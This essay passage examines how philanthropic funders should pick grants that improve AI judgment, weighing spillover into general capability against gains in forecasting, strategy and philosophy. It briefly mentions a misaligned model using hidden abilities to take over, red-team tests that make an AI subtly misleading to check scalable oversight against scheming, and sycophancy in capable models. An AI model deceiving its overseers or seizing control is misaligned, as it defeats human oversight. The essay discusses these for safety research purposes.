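Every number in this formula will be a guess, but using the formula is still better than picking the most important component or the most separable one, because either choice ignores the other terms.

### What scale will fix

In the Safetywashing study, Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will remain when developers scale up today's kind of model, and putting less effort into problems that scaling will probably solve. If a safety property rises reliably with general capability, people paid to improve capability will improve that property anyway. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that safety researchers may have little computing power once AI automates AI research, and shouldn't use it on goals that are roughly equivalent to making models smarter.

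In 2024, this advice would have steered a funder away from improving truthfulness as TruthfulQA measures it and towards reducing sycophancy, which was worse in more capable models. That choice looks good two years later, because brief training turned out to reduce sycophancy and companies have a commercial reason to leave some of it in. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for projects on AI forecasting and reasoning that closed in February 2026, points out that mild sycophancy often makes users more satisfied.

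The advice works less well as a final rule, because a component can rise with capability, arrive too late, and still respond to separate work. For example, training in judgment may add the points needed to close the gap. But until some developer uses that training, wisdom and capability may correlate perfectly, and a funder who followed the advice literally would reject it. A high correlation is therefore a good reason to ask for evidence that somebody can improve the component separately. It becomes a good reason to refuse the grant if there is no such evidence, or if the component will be good enough in time anyway.

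### Finnveden's tests of durability

Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought gives two tests of whether an improvement in AI judgment will last. A project should use computation instead of hand-built knowledge and avoid anything industry will do better.

A forecasting program with fixed steps fails the computation test because Finnveden expects future systems to move freely between base rates and other considerations, as good human forecasters do.

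The test about industry rules out some projects that would greatly improve judgment. Better methods of training on synthetic data would improve forecasting, and so would agents that can work for longer or use software designed for people. But companies already have huge incentives to develop these, so a philanthropist's contribution would soon make little difference.

The two tests are hard to pass together, because AI companies want methods that reliably turn computing power into better performance. The projects most likely to pass both have results that improve with more computing power but are hard to sell or hard for customers to recognise.

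A failed project may still be useful, because the people who worked on it will have learned skills they can use on later models. A striking demonstration could also persuade companies or governments to invest, even if its method is obsolete two years later. Finnveden is only moderately keen on demonstrations, since people may judge AI mostly by their general impression of how smart it is.

### Applying the tests

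To generate forecasting questions automatically, one AI would write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others would forecast the answers, and another would read the paper the next day and record what happened. This passes the computation test easily, since more computing produces more questions. In 2024, Finnveden worried mainly that models weren't quite good enough to make this easy.

That worry has faded, but the case for paying has also weakened. By April 2026, Forethought believed that people probably already wanted to invest in AI forecasting, and it expected good track records to help the tools win users. Training on such questions also mostly improves resolution, which tends to rise with general capability. A funder could do better by paying for questions that ordinary forecasting neglects, such as conditional ones, where AI has been weaker. Coefficient Giving wanted forecasts that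 guide action, such as what emissions would be under a particular carbon tax, and research into whether generated questions make AI forecasters more accurate.

If a model is trained only on text written before a certain date, researchers can ask it about later events and check its answers immediately. This is the best of Finnveden's examples for strategic judgment. The World Health Organization launched a campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide in 1955 and gave it up in 1969. Researchers could ask a model with no data after 1955 how the campaign would go, have it try several ways of reasoning, and see which ones led it to predict the trouble. They would still see only the results of the strategy that governments chose.

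The practical difficulty is finding out how old a piece of text is. Web pages change, so an article about an old event may contain a sentence added last year. Finnveden describes an early forecasting system whose developers let it read only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web. Researchers could instead check whether a page appears in an old copy of the web, or have an AI guess its age. Mistaking old text for new only wastes data, but the opposite mistake may reveal the answer.

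A developer could also train one model on all its text in chronological order and save copies along the way to get models with many cutoff dates. But the developer would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, without knowing whether the unusual order would make the model worse. The order might even make the model more capable, since it would constantly have to predict later text that it couldn't have memorised. Researchers should measure this spillover in small trials. For cutoffs a century or more ago, they would need mostly synthetic text, and Finnveden recommends leaving the general problem of training on such text to capabilities researchers.

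In April 2026, Forethought still suggested that the most useful near-term investment in forecasting might be infrastructure of this kind, including models with strict historical cutoffs. Companies have little commercial reason to sell an advisory model whose training data ends in 1955, so the project does well on both tests.

**Scalable oversight** is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. For example, a model might break a long argument into small steps so that a person can check a few at random. Finnveden thinks this research would help understanding more than engineering, because engineers usually have better feedback already.

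Finnveden also prefers methods that draw out what a model already knows over methods that teach it more. A misaligned model could use hidden abilities to take over, so it is safer for people to find and use those abilities than to add to them. This is a good argument about takeover, but these methods still have spillover, because a company that gets better answers from a model can use them to build the next one.

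Ren and colleagues are much less impressed by scalable oversight. They found that two datasets researchers often use to study it, GPQA (difficult science questions) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages), had correlations with general capability of 77.7% and 88.8%. They concluded that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of improving a model's answers.

Their result shows that those two datasets measure oversight poorly, which leaves open whether oversight itself is separable. A better experiment would use the same model throughout and compare how often people reach the truth with and without the method. Finnveden also proposes having a team make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether people notice. If they don't, nobody should trust the method with a scheming AI.

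AI companies need scalable oversight to train their own models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had teams working on it in 2024. Independent funders should therefore concentrate on political and interdisciplinary questions, such as what would follow from a treaty with China, which companies have less reason to study than whether a piece of code contains a hidden flaw. Experiments on how people respond to AI advice are also urgent because researchers can't make people forget the past five years, though they can give a model an old cutoff date at any time.

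Finnveden thought good benchmarks could motivate developers for years and show important people what AI can do. Researchers have since built several that measure forecasting accuracy. Coefficient Giving named ForecastBench, Bench to the Future and the Metaculus AI Benchmark, and required anyone who wanted to build another to make a strong case for it. It was more interested in measuring whether forecasts are relevant to decisions.

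There is some evidence that ForecastBench served as a demonstration. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote, in a reply to a critic of forecasting, that its projection of AI catching up with top human forecasters had interested senior US national security officials. This evidence is weak because the details are secret and the institute built the benchmark.

A new benchmark could still do harm if developers can improve their scores just by making models more capable. It would then encourage general progress and let companies advertise that progress as wisdom. A funder should ask for the benchmark's correlation with capability before launch, and for a version that compares methods on the same model.

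### Comparing two grants

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two equally expensive projects. One would raise a model's calibration by 10 points, and the other its strategic insight by 10. Eight of the calibration points are separate from capability, since developers can correct a model's confidence without teaching it much else. Only 2 of the strategic insight points are separate, because the other 8 come from making the model better at learning and reasoning in general.

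Assume that each point gained through capability requires one point of capability, so the spillovers are 2 and 8. Default progress would supply half of the separate gain in time for each project. The funder thinks strategic insight matters five times as much as calibration, and gives them importance weights of 10 and 2. Then

calibration grant = 2 × 8 × ½ − 2c = 8 − 2c

strategy grant = 10 × 2 × ½ − 8c = 10 − 8c

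| Harm per point of capability (c) | Calibration grant | Strategy grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −22 |

If extra capability does no harm, the strategy grant is better, even though only a fifth of its gain is separable. The most separable component is therefore not always the best one to fund. The calibration grant is better when c is above 1/3. The strategy grant does more harm than good when c is above 1.25, and the funder should refuse both grants when c is above 4.

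One third is a low threshold. The funder values a point of strategic insight at 10, so the ranking reverses once the harm from a point of capability reaches one thirtieth of that value.

The harm from an extra point of capability, c, is mostly lost time, because the separate gain already accounts for any judgment that the point brings. In the worked example, C rose by 10 a year, so one extra point brought the danger forward by about five weeks. The gap between capability and wisdom stayed the same, but people had five weeks less to finish alignment research, pass laws and build defences. A funder should use a high value of c if they expect alignment researchers to finish barely in time, or not quite, and can use a low one if they think people would waste the extra weeks. Two funders could agree completely about the science of AI judgment and still choose different grants because they disagree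 about how much those weeks matter.

The ranking also depends on the other guesses. If strategic insight had an importance of 8 instead of 10, its grant would be worth 8 − 8c, and the calibration grant would rank higher whenever capability did any harm. The formula also leaves out misuse, which is a greater danger with strategy. If the risk that invaders or a misaligned AI would use the new skill lowered the strategy grant's value by 2 points, the grant would lose its whole lead even at c = 0.

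### Whether small grants can do harm

Coefficient Giving considered the danger that its projects would accelerate AI by producing useful training data or encouraging developers to compete on benchmarks, even though a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars is small next to the many billions the industry spends. It judged that the overall effect would probably be good because the funding was modest, the projects dealt with particular uses of models rather than fundamental improvements, and the work should make models better calibrated and more transparent. It also tried to define the call to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities.

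The size of the funding is the weakest of these reasons. If no major developer adopts a project's method, the project has negligible spillover, but it also loses most of its effect on the judgment of leading models. If every major developer adopts the method, both effects could be large, even if the grant was small. In the example, the threshold would still be c = 1/3 if both grants had a thousandth of their effect.

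A gain of a given size matters more when the component it improves is neglected. Suppose a small team finds a training trick that helps both strategy and coding. Thousands of people are trying to improve coding, so someone else would probably have found a similar trick within months, and the spillover into coding would matter only for those months. If hardly anyone is working on strategy, the gain there could last for years. A funder who relies on this argument should be able to explain why other people would soon find the capability gain but not the gain in judgment.

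### Whether companies will do the easy work anyway

Developers may need less help from philanthropists with components that are easier to separate. If companies would supply three-quarters of the separate gain in calibration, instead of half, the calibration grant would be worth 4 − 2c, and the strategy grant would be the better choice for any c below 1.

Companies don't do everything that is easy. Coefficient Giving expected them to build capable general assistants, add search, and make models invent facts less often, because customers care about these. It also expected them to leave unfixed many subtler errors and biases that don't hurt sales. A lawyer will soon notice an invented court case, but a health minister is much less likely to notice that an AI adviser has exaggerated a plan's chance of success, and may well prefer the exaggeration.

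A funder can therefore ask whether paying customers would notice an improvement and want it. If they would, companies will probably make it. If they wouldn't, even a simple project may be well worth funding, provided that developers will adopt the result. Coefficient Giving hoped that public, regularly updated evaluations would lead companies to compete to improve qualities that users can't easily judge. Such evaluations would be a cheap way to get calibration from companies that know how to provide it but haven't made the effort.

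### Whether measurable work crowds out important work

A funder can tell whether a forecasting project worked because forecasts can be scored, but there is no similar score for judgment about whether to exterminate a species. Coefficient Giving's funding call covered both forecasting and sound reasoning in general. Coefficient Giving was more confident about its plans for forecasting and expected to fund more projects there, though it said this might change.

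*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* criticizes this sort of preference. Its author was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, and so had some reason to want forecasting to matter. The piece estimates that funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. It argues that they can point to few decisions that demonstrably improved as a result, whereas other charities can point to lives saved or laws passed. It also argues that supporters started with a tool they enjoyed using and then looked for problems it could solve.

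The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied that forecasts had informed AI companies' policies on when to scale up their models, advice to national security officials, and Coefficient Giving's own grants. Much of this is confidential. The chief executive compared forecasting to other research with diffuse public benefits, such as the statistics site Our World in Data, and argued that AI will make good forecasts much cheaper, but acknowledged that the impact so far has been "far from the dream". Someone from the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, thought that funders had put too much into platforms and research and too little into helping institutions use forecasts.

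The critic probably underrates benefits that nobody can publish, but the argument is still a good warning for funders of AI wisdom. AI forecasters have improved enormously, and funders could easily mistake their scores for the goal. In the formula, a project that improves a score without improving decisions has zero importance.

Funders could measure the quality of decisions where possible. For example, they could give officials realistic policy problems, with and without an AI forecaster, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which officials had help. They could also reserve part of their budget for components that nobody can measure well yet, and use some of that money to develop measures. Otherwise, they will favor calibration over strategic and philosophical competence in every funding round, regardless of how important each is.

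### When to test before making a large grant

A funder should run a cheap test before making a large grant if the result could change the decision. Suppose c is ½, so the calibration grant is worth 7. The strategy grant is worth 17 if 4 of its 10 points are separate and −5 if none are, and the funder thinks the two cases are equally likely. Its average value is 6, so without more information the funder should choose calibration.

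A perfect test would let the funder choose the strategy grant when it is worth 17 points and the calibration grant otherwise, for an average of 12, which is 5 more than without the test. Even a test that gave the wrong answer one time in five would add 2.8 points. If the calibration grant costs $1 million for its 7 points, those 2.8 points are worth about $400,000, so a $50,000 pilot study would be well worth funding first.

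But if c were above 3, the calibration grant would win even if 4 points of the strategy gain were separate, and the test would waste money. A test also has to finish in time to matter and needs a way to measure the component. For calibration, existing experiments are good enough that a funder can go straight to larger grants and require grantees to measure the spillover. For strategic competence, a pilot should come first, such as the comparison between training on small strategic problems and training on mathematics. For strong philosophical competence, researchers first need to learn whether expert judges can agree on which answers are better.

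Some work shouldn't wait for a test of separability. For example, Forethought recommends recording experts' discussions and decisions. If AI progress becomes very fast, more computing power won't recover discussions that nobody recorded. These records could also help companies automate research, so the funder might want to control who can use them.

Applicants shouldn't be the only people who measure separability. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary capabilities work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, and "wisdom" would be an equally attractive label. They also doubt that informal norms are enough to prevent this. Early researchers who studied how well models handle corrupted data proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers drifted towards measures that didn't. A funder could instead specify a test of judgment and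 a test of general capability in the grant agreement, before the work begins, and pay somebody independent to run them.

### What funders paid for in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's call had the largest planned budget of the recent programmes, at about $8–10 million. Coefficient Giving expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. It said that people will have to make many important decisions about AI, possibly under severe time pressure, and are likely to make significant mistakes. Its suggested projects included AI forecasters, fact-checkers, tools that break vague questions into forecastable ones, and tests of sycophancy and calibration.

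It mainly judged applications by how likely they were to succeed and how much they could improve high-stakes decisions. It also wanted applicants to explain how their approach differed from current practice, which helps estimate the missing share. Neither main criterion required measuring capability spillover.

Coefficient Giving did not distribute the full amount as planned. In late February 2026, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects from the call than it had originally announced. The fund closed on March 30, but Coefficient Giving continues to make what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. It gave no reason in either announcement, so the closure isn't good evidence that it had come to agree with forecasting's critics.

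The Future of Life Foundation has spent smaller sums on tools for people. Its 2025 *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each for twelve weeks of work on AI tools for coordination and for forming accurate beliefs. The foundation feared that rapid change would leave leaders disoriented or unable to coordinate, and hoped that better tools would defuse races and prevent catastrophic mistakes. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects continued afterwards, some with the foundation's support, and further fellowships were uncertain.

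FLF's 2026 competition on COVID-19, black holes and eggs had about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. FLF wanted methods that would scale with better AI or more computing, which is close to Finnveden's computation test. It estimated a 75% chance that a $50,000 winner would be offered further funded work, so the competition was partly a cheap test before larger grants. FLF also hoped to use the results in its own planning, and thought great entries could influence how it and others spend millions of dollars a year.

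Interest extends beyond organisations worried about catastrophe. The Sloan Foundation (2026) gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, $100,000 to pilot ways of using AI to help groups solve complex problems together.

Most of these programmes pay for forecasting or for tools that help people reason. Strategic competence is mostly a secondary concern, as in Coefficient Giving's interest in AI that writes scenarios or runs wargames. Philosophy has received much less than forecasting. After the AI Impacts essay prizes in 2024, the next contest on the subject was Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), which has $11,000 in prizes from Forethought. Coefficient Giving had planned to spend more than 700 times as much on its call.

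The philosophy competition could still be good value as a test. Entrants had until October 31 to submit up to three essays written mainly by AI, along with a report on how they produced each one. A committee of philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge the essays, with results due at the end of January 2027. Almost half of the money, $5,000, is for creative methods. If entrants used the same model in different ways and got essays of very different quality, that would suggest something besides general capability affects the quality of AI philosophy.

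The evidence would be messy, because entrants may give the AI some guidance and will presumably submit only their best essays. The organisers could then run, without human guidance, the winning method on several models and several methods on one model. The same philosophers could grade the essays without knowing which model or method produced them. If the winning method helped only the most capable models, or if all the methods did equally well on the same model, a funder would have good reason to hesitate before paying for a much larger project on AI philosophy.
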